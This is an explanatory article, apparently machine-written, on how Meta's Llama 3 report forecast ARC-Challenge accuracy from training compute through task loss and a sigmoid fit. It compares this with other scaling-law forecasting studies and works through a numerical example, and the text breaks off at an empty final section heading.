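# Llama 3's two-step method for forecasting benchmark accuracy from training compute

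## Forecasting a model's test score before training it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The largest models cost so much that a developer can usually afford to train each one only once, so developers want to know beforehand how a model will score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method for forecasting this score. The first step uses a curve to predict the probability a model will give the correct answers from the amount of computing used to train it, and the second uses another curve to predict the share of questions the model will get right from that probability.

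Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,000 specialised processors. A developer that can forecast the result of such a run can compare designs or training data while they are still easy to change. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, has also cited safety as a reason for forecasting, because knowing roughly what a model will be able to do helps in deciding how to release it.

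### What scaling laws predict

Developers measure training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches Meta's figure.

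The usual measure of success in training is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.61, so lower is better. The model's loss is the average NLL over many tokens of ordinary text.

Kaplan and colleagues found that when compute is allocated well, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A curve like this, fitted to small models and extended to larger ones, is called a scaling law.

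The same compute can pay for a big model that reads little or a smaller one that reads more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance, and fitted the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, since nobody can predict text perfectly; the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite training. The model with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute is the compute-optimal model. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model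 of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a large range of tests for the same compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later rebuilt part of their data and disputed the confidence intervals on the fitted formula.

Many developers now deliberately over-train small models, giving them more data than is compute-optimal for their size, because small models are cheaper to run after training.

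### Why loss is not a score

A good scaling law lets a developer predict a model's loss before training it. Converting that loss into a test score is harder, as one question from the benchmark Meta used shows. The question is which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness.

One common way to score such a question is ranked classification. The testing software feeds the model the question, reads the probability the model gives each option as the continuation, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. (In the letter format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks A, B, C or D.) The probabilities below are invented examples for three models of increasing size.

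| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "luster" (correct) | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Probability of "mass" | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Probability of "weight" | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Probability of "hardness" | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| NLL of "luster" | 6.91 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| The same, per character | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Model's answer | hardness | hardness | luster |
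| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The medium model gave the correct answer twenty times the probability that the small model did, but its score on the question was the same because the probability of "hardness" rose too. Perhaps the medium model has only learned that a physical property should come next, which makes all four options more likely. Over a whole test, a series of models can improve like this for a long time while accuracy stays near 25%, the score expected from guessing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, attribute much of the difficulty of forecasting to the fact that accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

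When an answer runs to several tokens, their probabilities multiply and their NLLs add up, so long answers score worse just because they are long. Dividing the NLL by the answer's length in characters or bytes, as in the per-character row, corrects for that. The average of this figure over all the correct answers in a test is the task loss, which links the two steps of Meta's method.

The mineral question belongs to ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which is unrelated to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school examinations, written for pupils of about 8 to 13 and mostly with four options. They then ran two simple programs on them. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence supporting each option, and the other looked for words that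 often occur together. The Challenge set contains only the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong. It excludes a question about what a barometer measures, because many web pages mention barometers and pressure in the same sentence. The mineral question stayed in because "mineral" often occurs with "hardness", which is a wrong answer.

The test portion has 1,172 questions, so a model that guessed every answer would typically score a little over one percentage point above or below 25%, which makes tiny improvements near that level hard to detect. In 2018, none of the systems that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing. The test stopped being hard for leading models long ago, but *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still uses it to compare smaller ones.

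### The dispute over abrupt abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did far better. If abilities appear this suddenly, extrapolating from small models' scores won't predict how well larger models will do.

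Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady improvement on single tokens produces a steep rise in the score. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance under the strict scoring. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, used all-or-nothing measures that gave credit only for matching the text exactly or for ranking the right option first.

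*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of the correct answer. Even with these measures, scores began to rise only once the general loss had fallen below a certain level.

For forecasting, the two camps are closer than they sound. Wei and colleagues had themselves measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the BIG-Bench tasks, and found it improving in small models whose scores were still close to random. But they had no way to use that improvement to predict when the score would start to rise, and showing that the sharp rise comes from the scoring method is not enough by itself to predict where it will occur.

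### Forecasts before Llama 3

People had been trying to forecast benchmark accuracy from loss since GPT-3. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) plotted the published accuracy of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes, in 11 categories of task, against their general loss. Finnveden fitted straight lines and sigmoids (S-shaped curves) to the points, then used Kaplan's laws to estimate what loss larger models would reach. This was already a two-step forecast. Finnveden warned that with noisy data, it is hard to tell where an S-curve will bend unless many of the points lie beyond the bend, and this applies to all later forecasts of this kind. Finnveden later added results from Google's PaLM models and GPT-4 to check the projections.

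OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more direct method, which predicts test performance from compute without first predicting loss. The test was HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that the negative of this average fell roughly as a power of compute. The logarithm helps because it clearly shows a rise from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, which would barely change an ordinary average. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, and says it extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The forecast was very accurate for the group of problems plotted in the report.

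This success needs some qualification. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and plotted only the third easiest. It says the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group. The company also withheld GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders cannot redo the fit. In addition, the forecast was for the mean log pass rate, while people quote the ordinary average. Two problems with pass rates of 50% each have the same mean log as two with 25% and 100%, but the ordinary averages are 50% and 62.5%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of this general type on past models. On the benchmark examined, the forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, but unreliable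 when it included only smaller models.

A few months after GPT-4, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the two-step idea more broadly. It gathered results for 36 model sizes from 11 families, estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training data, and fitted sigmoid curves relating loss to score. It then held out the strongest models and tried to predict their scores. Forecasts of overall scores on MMLU and on a hard subset of BIG-Bench missed by 6 percentage points on average over a tenfold increase in compute. Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some forecasts were far off, particularly for multiple-choice tasks.

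Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had the advantage of training their own models, 104 of them, under controlled conditions. Their first curve led from compute, and the ratio of data to parameters, to loss on general web text. The second led from that loss, L, to the error rate averaged over 17 tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

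with ε, k and γ fitted to the data. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. Using 20 times less compute than the target model needed, they predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.05% of its value. That figure flatters the method somewhat. They had picked the 17 tasks because a small model already did well above chance on them, and when they dropped the largest model from the second fit the error jumped from 0.05% to 10.64%, which is Finnveden's warning in numbers.

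Averaging also hid much of the error on individual tasks. For the same target model, the prediction was off by 5% for ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge, and by 26% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. With other training data, the HellaSwag error reached about 80%. Errors on single tasks can cancel in an average, but that doesn't help a developer who cares about one particular test.

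Meta's version, four months later, used the task loss, so its first curve predicted the loss on the test questions themselves from training compute. Finnveden, Epoch AI and Gadre's team had all used the loss on general text, which can improve because a model has become better at, say, computer code, with little effect on school science. Meta also showed the forecast for a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, where errors could not cancel out as they can in an average over several benchmarks. The forecast was for a model at the leading edge of its time, trained with more than 6,000 times the compute of the largest model in Gadre's experiments.

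## How Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's score, and how close it came

Meta used the same set of small models to decide how many parameters to give its largest model and to forecast that model's score. In less than two pages, Meta describes the choice of size fairly precisely but the forecast only briefly, so readers have to work out parts of the method from the plots.

### Finding the compute-optimal models

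Meta chose ten compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs and trained models of several sizes at each, ranging overall from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. It then measured each model's loss on text kept out of training. With compute fixed, a larger model trains on less text, and loss rises when a model has either too few parameters or too little training text. A plot of loss against training tokens is therefore U-shaped at each budget. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget.

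Meta gave each small model its own complete training run. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak that depended on the model's size, then fell gradually to a tenth of that peak. Loss usually drops as the learning rate falls, so stopping a run halfway would give a misleadingly high loss.

These experiments used little compute compared with the final run. Training one model at each of the ten budgets takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs in total. Meta does not give the number of models, but even training ten at every budget would have taken only 0.4% of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

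The parabolas gave Meta a best number of training tokens for each budget, and it fitted these with a power law:

N*(C) = A · C^α

Here C is training compute and N* is the best number of training tokens, though Hoffmann and colleagues used N for parameters. Extrapolating the fit to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

Checking this with the coefficients in Meta's text gives a very different answer. The text has α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, while the plot of the same fit has 0.537 and 0.299, so Meta seems to have cut off the last digit instead of rounding. Because C is a 26-digit number, changing α by 0.001 changes the number of tokens by 6%. In the first three rows below, the number of parameters is C / (6 × tokens), where C is the training compute.

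| Coefficients | α | A | Training tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Meta's text | 0.53 | 0.29 | 10.5 trillion | 605 billion |
| On Meta's plot | 0.537 | 0.299 | 16.3 trillion | 389 billion |
| The plot's values, rounded to two places | 0.54 | 0.30 | 19.5 trillion | 325 billion |
| Meta's stated result | – | – | 16.55 trillion | 402 billion |

Meta's stated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens doesn't quite fit the compute budget either. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 5% over budget. This gap makes little difference in practice, because Meta found that the parabolas became flatter as compute grew, so models somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum should do almost as well. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

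Since α is slightly above one half, the best amount of data grows a little faster with compute than the best model size does. The fit implies about 23 tokens per parameter at 10²² FLOPs and about 41 at Llama 3 405B's budget, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

The forecast applies only to compute-optimal models, and Llama 3.1 8B illustrates why. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal for its size. This took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost as much compute as Meta had used for Llama 2 70B, the largest model of the previous generation. Meta's fact sheet *Llama 3.1 8B* gives the smaller model's ARC-Challenge score as 79.7%. Meta reports 85.3% for Llama 2 70B, even though it had improved its training data between the two models. A curve based only on compute would predict about the same score for both.

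### From compute to task loss

For the first step of the forecast, Meta took the task loss of the compute-optimal models on ARC-Challenge and fitted a straight line relating it to training compute. Meta does not give the formula, but the line is almost certainly in the logarithm of compute:

L = a − b · log₁₀ C

where L is the task loss, and a and b come from the fit. The compute axis of Meta's plot is logarithmic, and a straight line in plain FLOPs would soon send the loss below zero, which is impossible. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the task loss by the same amount, b.

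Suppose the task loss is 1.40 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.33 at 10²² (these numbers are invented). The loss falls by 0.07 over two tenfold increases in compute, so b is 0.035. Going from 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is a 3,800-fold increase, or 3.58 tenfold increases, so the forecast loss for the large model is 1.33 − 3.58 × 0.035, or 1.205.

This line would also reach zero eventually, but the shape of the curve makes little difference over a narrow range, and the task-loss axis on Meta's plot runs only from 1.20 to 1.40. In the invented example, a power law through the same two points would predict 1.213 instead of 1.205.

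This step excludes the Llama 2 models because Meta trained them on different data, and the line has to describe models trained on the Llama 3 data. The lowest point of a parabola usually falls between two models that Meta trained, and Meta doesn't say whether it used the task loss of the nearest model or estimated one in between. The labels on the compute axis start at 10²⁰, so Meta may have left the smallest models out of this fit. If it did, it fitted the line to about a hundredfold range of compute and extended it 3,800-fold beyond that range.

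### From task loss to accuracy

In the second step, Meta fitted a sigmoid that converts task loss into accuracy. It doesn't print the formula, but for a test with four options a common choice is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Predicted accuracy is 25%, the score from guessing, when task loss is high, and it approaches 100% when task loss is low. L₀ is the task loss at which accuracy is 62.5%, halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as task loss falls. In the invented example, if L₀ is 1.265 and k is 48, a task loss of 1.205 gives an accuracy of 96%. Together, the two steps convert a compute budget into a predicted score.

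The small models alone probably could not have determined L₀ and k. Like the models with similar compute that Wei and colleagues examined on MMLU, they may have done no better than guessing, at least if they had to pick a letter. In that case, Finnveden's warning about locating the bend of an S-curve applies. Meta therefore added the Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Meta reports ARC-Challenge scores of 53.7%, 67.6% and 85.3% for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If the fit used these scores, three models from an older family set most of the curve's rise.

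Combining the two groups assumes that models trained on different data share one curve. The two generations also split text into tokens differently. On a sample of English, Meta found that a Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters on average and a Llama 2 token 3.17, so losses per token would not be comparable. Measuring task loss per character avoids this problem.

The score also depends on how Meta measured accuracy. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* describes the letter format for ARC-Challenge, with 25 examples in the prompt. Meta does not state whether the forecast plot uses this format, but it probably does. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) measured 64% for Llama 3.1 70B when each option was scored separately and 93% when the prompt listed them all. The accuracy axis on Meta's plot goes up to 100%, and even the 405-billion-parameter model would probably have finished far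 below that if each option had been scored separately.

The task loss is harder to interpret. Meta labels it as normalised NLL per character, which suggests that it is measured over the full text of the answer, because a single letter needs no correction for length. But if the logarithm is natural, a loss of 1.2 per character gives a six-letter answer such as "luster" a probability below one in a thousand, which seems very low for such a strong model. Measuring the loss on the answer's letter alone doesn't fit well either. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four letters has an NLL of 1.39, close to the top of Meta's axis, but a model that picks the right letter 96% of the time should have an NLL far below 1.2. Since Meta does not define the normalisation, it isn't safe to compare these values with those from other studies.

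### How close the forecast came

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and adds that it "only slightly underestimates" the finished model's performance. Llama 3 405B scored 96.1% on ARC-Challenge, with a margin of 1.1 percentage points either way. (The version that Meta went on to train as an assistant scored 96.9%, with no examples in the prompt.) A score of 96.1% corresponds to 1,126 correct answers out of 1,172, and the margin comes from the standard formula for a proportion:

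1.96 × √(0.961 × 0.039 / 1,172) = 0.011

This margin accounts only for the test being a limited sample of possible questions, and Meta points out that the real uncertainty is larger. Meta gives no error range for the forecast itself. It also doesn't publish the predicted score or the coefficients of the line and the sigmoid, so nobody can calculate the forecast's error exactly from the published numbers. Meta writes that its method can produce a forecast before training starts but, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, doesn't say when it made this one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which also predicts the NLL of the answers from compute and then accuracy from that NLL, gives both a forecast of 0.3837 and a result of 0.3865 for a set of tests called CORE.

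Meta describes the forecast as an extrapolation "over four orders of magnitude". Training compute increases 3,800-fold, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, from the largest of the small models to Llama 3 405B, and only the first step extrapolates across that whole range. The second step's fit included Llama 2 70B, which used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 1/50 of Llama 3 405B's compute.

The first step therefore had more room to go wrong, but ARC-Challenge is a poor test for detecting its errors. Near the top of a sigmoid, even a sizeable error in task loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. On a curve running from 25% to 100%, the slope at 96% is only about a fifth of the slope at the midpoint. If b had come out as 0.030 instead of 0.035 in the invented example, the predicted task loss would have been 1.223 instead of 1.205, and the predicted accuracy would have fallen from 96% to 91%. On a harder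 test, where a task loss of 1.205 was the midpoint of the curve, the same error would have lowered the forecast from 62.5% to 48%.

When accuracy is close to 100%, a small gap in score can also mean a proportionally large difference in the number of mistakes. A forecast of 94.1% would have been only two points too low but would have implied 69 wrong answers instead of 46.

Much cruder forecasts would also have come close. Llama 2 70B had already scored 85.3%, so a better model had to score between that and 100%. A guess at the middle of that range would have been off by about 3.5 points. GPT-4, which came out more than a year before Llama 3 405B, had scored 96.3%, so a forecast that Meta would catch up with OpenAI would have been off by 0.2 points.

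The straight line cannot have badly overestimated how much task loss would improve, even after a 3,800-fold extrapolation. If task loss had stopped improving at Llama 2 70B's level, Llama 3 405B would have scored around 85%, and the forecast would have been roughly ten points too high. But the published result isn't enough to tell whether the forecast of task loss was very good or mediocre.

Meta could have chosen a more demanding example, such as OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science test. Llama 3 405B scored 49.2% on it, so a forecast could have been much too high or much too low. Meta refers to forecasting performance on "benchmark data sets" but shows only ARC-Challenge. Readers can't tell whether Meta tried other tests, or whether the method did equally well on them.

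### Choosing training data, and later use at Meta

Meta also used a similar method to choose its training data. It trained several small models on one mixture of sources, predicted how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and repeated the process for other mixtures. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and checked the results on several important benchmarks. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

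Choosing between data mixtures is easier than predicting a score because Meta only needed the forecasts to rank the mixtures correctly. An error that raised or lowered every forecast by the same amount would not have changed the choice. The extra check with a larger model gave Meta a chance to catch a bad choice before the most expensive run.

Meta does not appear to have published another forecast of this kind. The closest later example is *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which presents the first model in a new family. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to compare how much compute different training methods need to reach the same performance. It concluded that its new methods need less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model. The announcement contains no predicted test score to compare with a result. Six months later, *Muse Wonder* (2026)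 introduced a stronger series of models as the next step on what Meta calls its "scaling ladder".

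## Making the forecast with published numbers

Meta did not publish its coefficients, so the worked example uses those in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). That paper adapts the method to over-trained models and gives the coefficients of both fits for eight tests. It also reports the error of each step separately, so a reader can work through a forecast from model size to test score and see how far off each step was.

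### The small models and the two formulas

The target models came from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The "7B" model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, and the "13B" model has 13.2 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens. The 7B model therefore trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models on the same data mixture, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, just under 1% of the combined compute of the 7B and 13B target models. Unlike Meta, they didn't search for compute-optimal models first, which saved many training runs. They still had to extrapolate far, since the 7B model used about 80 times the compute of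 the largest small model and the 13B model about 200 times.

The first step borrows the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for general text, but L is now the task loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each test has its own five coefficients, fitted to the 16 small models. To reduce noise, Bhagia and colleagues averaged each model's task loss over its last five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

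The second step is a sigmoid with four coefficients:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ and k again set the midpoint and steepness, but the fit now also sets the highest accuracy, b, and the lowest, a + b, where a is negative. Bhagia and colleagues fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 training runs, after discarding the first tenth of each run and smoothing the rest. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the fit stable when the small models are too weak to show where the top of the curve lies.

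### ARC-Challenge, worked through

For ARC-Challenge, the first fitted formula is

L(N, D) = 702,974.93/N^0.79 + 38.45/D^0.20 + 0.65

Putting in the 7B model's 6.89 × 10⁹ parameters and 3.95 × 10¹² tokens gives

L = 0.012 + 0.116 + 0.65 = 0.778

The fitted sigmoid for the same test then gives the accuracy:

Acc = 1.00 − 0.78 / (1 + e^(−5.91 × (0.778 − 0.71))) = 1.00 − 0.78/1.67 = 0.53

Bhagia and colleagues report that their forecast was too low by 10.4 percentage points, or 16.9% of the model's actual score. The score must therefore have been about 61.5% (10.4 divided by 0.169), and the forecast about 51%.

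The difference between 51% and the 53% calculated above probably comes from rounding. An exponent printed as 0.20 could be anything from 0.195 to 0.205, and because D is a 13-digit number, that range alone moves the forecast between 51% and 55%. The printed coefficients for MMLU also give a forecast that is too high, 51.5% for the 7B model, which scored about 49%, although the original forecast missed by only 0.6 points. Forecasts made with the printed coefficients could therefore be off by a couple of points because of rounding.

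### How errors grow between the steps

The table gives the errors for the 7B model. The first three columns of figures are relative errors, and the second is the sigmoid's error when given the model's actual task loss. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the final one uses loss on general web text instead of task loss to link compute to accuracy.

| Test | Task loss | Accuracy from actual task loss | Accuracy, both steps | Miss, in points | Miss with general text loss |
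|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 0.9 |

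On ARC-Challenge, the first step predicted a task loss 7.0% too high, an error of about 0.05. The sigmoid is steepest at L₀, where its slope is 0.78 × 5.91 / 4, or 1.15, so an error of 0.05 in task loss there shifts the predicted accuracy by about 6 points. The 7B model was close to that part of the curve. Even with the model's actual task loss, the sigmoid predicted an accuracy 4.7 points (7.6%) too low. The first step caused the remaining 5.7 points of the miss, close to the 6 points estimated from the slope.

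On ARC-Challenge, the largest small model, with the longest training, scored about 40%, but the fitted sigmoid is steepest at an accuracy of 61%, well beyond the data. Finnveden warned about this situation in 2020. The forecast can still be accurate, though. On MMLU, the same small model scored about 36% and the curve is steepest at 63%, yet the sigmoid was off by only 0.3%.

MMLU's curve is almost as steep as ARC-Challenge's. Its forecast missed by much less because both fits were more accurate. HellaSwag's curve is about twice as steep at its midpoint, but the forecast missed by only 1.2 points because the predicted task loss was almost exactly right. On CommonsenseQA, whose curve is much flatter, an 11.7% error in task loss shifted the predicted accuracy by only about 3 points.

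The errors can also cancel. On Social IQa, each step was off by more than 4% but the final forecast was off by only 2%, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both fits were good. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) objects to two-step forecasts because errors from the two steps compound.

### Compute alone, or parameters and data separately

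Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting task loss from compute alone, as Meta did, but with a power law instead of a straight line. On MMLU, the error in the predicted task loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% for the 7B model, and from 0.2% to 5.2% for the 13B model. Like Llama 3.1 8B, the 7B model is over-trained, and a forecast from compute alone can't account for that. The same compute could have trained a 37-billion-parameter model on 0.74 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. With the printed MMLU coefficients, the predicted accuracy is 53.1% for that model and 51.5% for the 7B model.

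Forecasting from compute alone worked better on the two ARC tests. For the 7B model, it cut the error in task loss from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Challenge, this may be because model size has little effect in the fitted formula. The parameter term adds only 0.012 to the 7B model's predicted loss, so the formula predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would barely do better. It also predicts that task loss will fall by 0.010 from the 7B model to the 13B model, but the reported errors imply a fall of about 0.025. Perhaps 16 small models were too few to separate the effects of size and data on a noisy test.

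A developer that keeps the ratio of data to parameters nearly constant, as Meta did, loses little accuracy by forecasting from compute alone. If the target model is over-trained, separate terms for parameters and data are usually worth including.

### Which loss should link the steps

Using the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, cut the forecast error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9. The average error over the eight tests also fell, from 3.8 points to about 2 for the 7B model and from about 4 to a little over 3 for the 13B model. But the forecasts got worse on four tests for the 7B model and on six for the 13B model.

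The forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag were among those that got worse for both models. Bhagia and colleagues give these two tests the most weight because each has more than 10,000 questions, while the others have between 500 and about 2,400. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score of 49% has a sampling margin of about 4.4 points either way, and the 5.2-point miss there is weak evidence about the method. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ARC-Challenge miss, because the margin there is about 2.8 points. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 may resemble some of the tests, and they recommend task loss as the safer general choice because a new test may cover subjects that are rare in C4.

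According to Krajewski and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one curve to predict the loss on general training text from compute, and a second to predict performance from that loss. The second curve is fitted to models in which the ability has already emerged. This avoids fitting a curve to scores from guessing, but it requires small models that do better than guessing.

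Later work gives reasons to doubt general text loss on harder tests. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six tests, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Loss on worked solutions did no better, at 0.33, so a loss tied to the test isn't necessarily a good predictor. Patel and colleagues reached 0.81 by combining many measures of how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution, with weights learned from scores on other tests. Ranking models from different families is a different task from extrapolating within one family, but in a separate experiment similar measures also roughly halved the error in predicting accuracy later in training,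 over an 18-fold increase in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the assumption that a single average loss can predict every score, and proposes a neural network that uses the probabilities of individual tokens.

Because accuracy also depends on the wrong options, Bhagia and colleagues tested a third link, a loss that compares the correct answer with the alternatives. It reduced the second step's average error from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the complete forecasts got worse overall. For the 7B model, the error on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points.

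On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 by this measure, and a model with 83% accuracy has a loss of 0.65. Because these losses differ by only 0.04, a small error in the predicted loss causes a much larger error in the predicted accuracy. For the 13B model, an error of 0.6% in the loss became an error of 2.9% in accuracy. To be useful for forecasting, a loss measure has to be easy to predict from small models as well as closely related to accuracy.

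### Ranked classification or the letter format

All the forecasts above are for ranked classification, so the 7B model's 61.5% on ARC-Challenge is not comparable with Llama 3 405B's 96.1%. Forecasting scores in the letter format is harder because models with fewer than several billion parameters do no better than guessing. The 16 small models were therefore no use for the second fit. Meta could add its Llama 2 models to that fit, but Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints from the target models' own training.

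In both runs, letter-format accuracy started at chance, rose rapidly and then improved slowly. For each model, the rapid rise came at the same point on every test, after about 0.3 trillion tokens for the 7B model and 0.17 trillion for the 13B model. The models were probably learning how to answer with a letter, since they were unlikely to learn so many subjects at once. A sigmoid couldn't fit the whole path, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted only the slow final phase, with a separate curve for each model.

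They tried this on MMLU and missed by only 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 13B model. But the fits used checkpoints from as late as halfway through the 7B model's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B model's. A developer could still stop a disappointing run at that point, but would already have used much of the compute that the forecast was meant to save.

Tests that require a written answer can cause the same problem. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made two-step forecasts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using ten models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. The forecasts linked compute to accuracy through the loss on worked solutions. Models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most about 2% of the problems, so the fitted sigmoid was almost flat and the forecasts missed by 16 to 24 points.

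They then fitted the sigmoid to eleven stronger models from outside the family, which gave a good fit for the second step. The overall forecasts were still poor when the first step had to extrapolate far, because the largest model was close to the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in its predicted loss became large errors in accuracy. A developer also can't use outside models this way if the model it is training is stronger than any of those available to it.

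### How much to spend, and when to expect trouble

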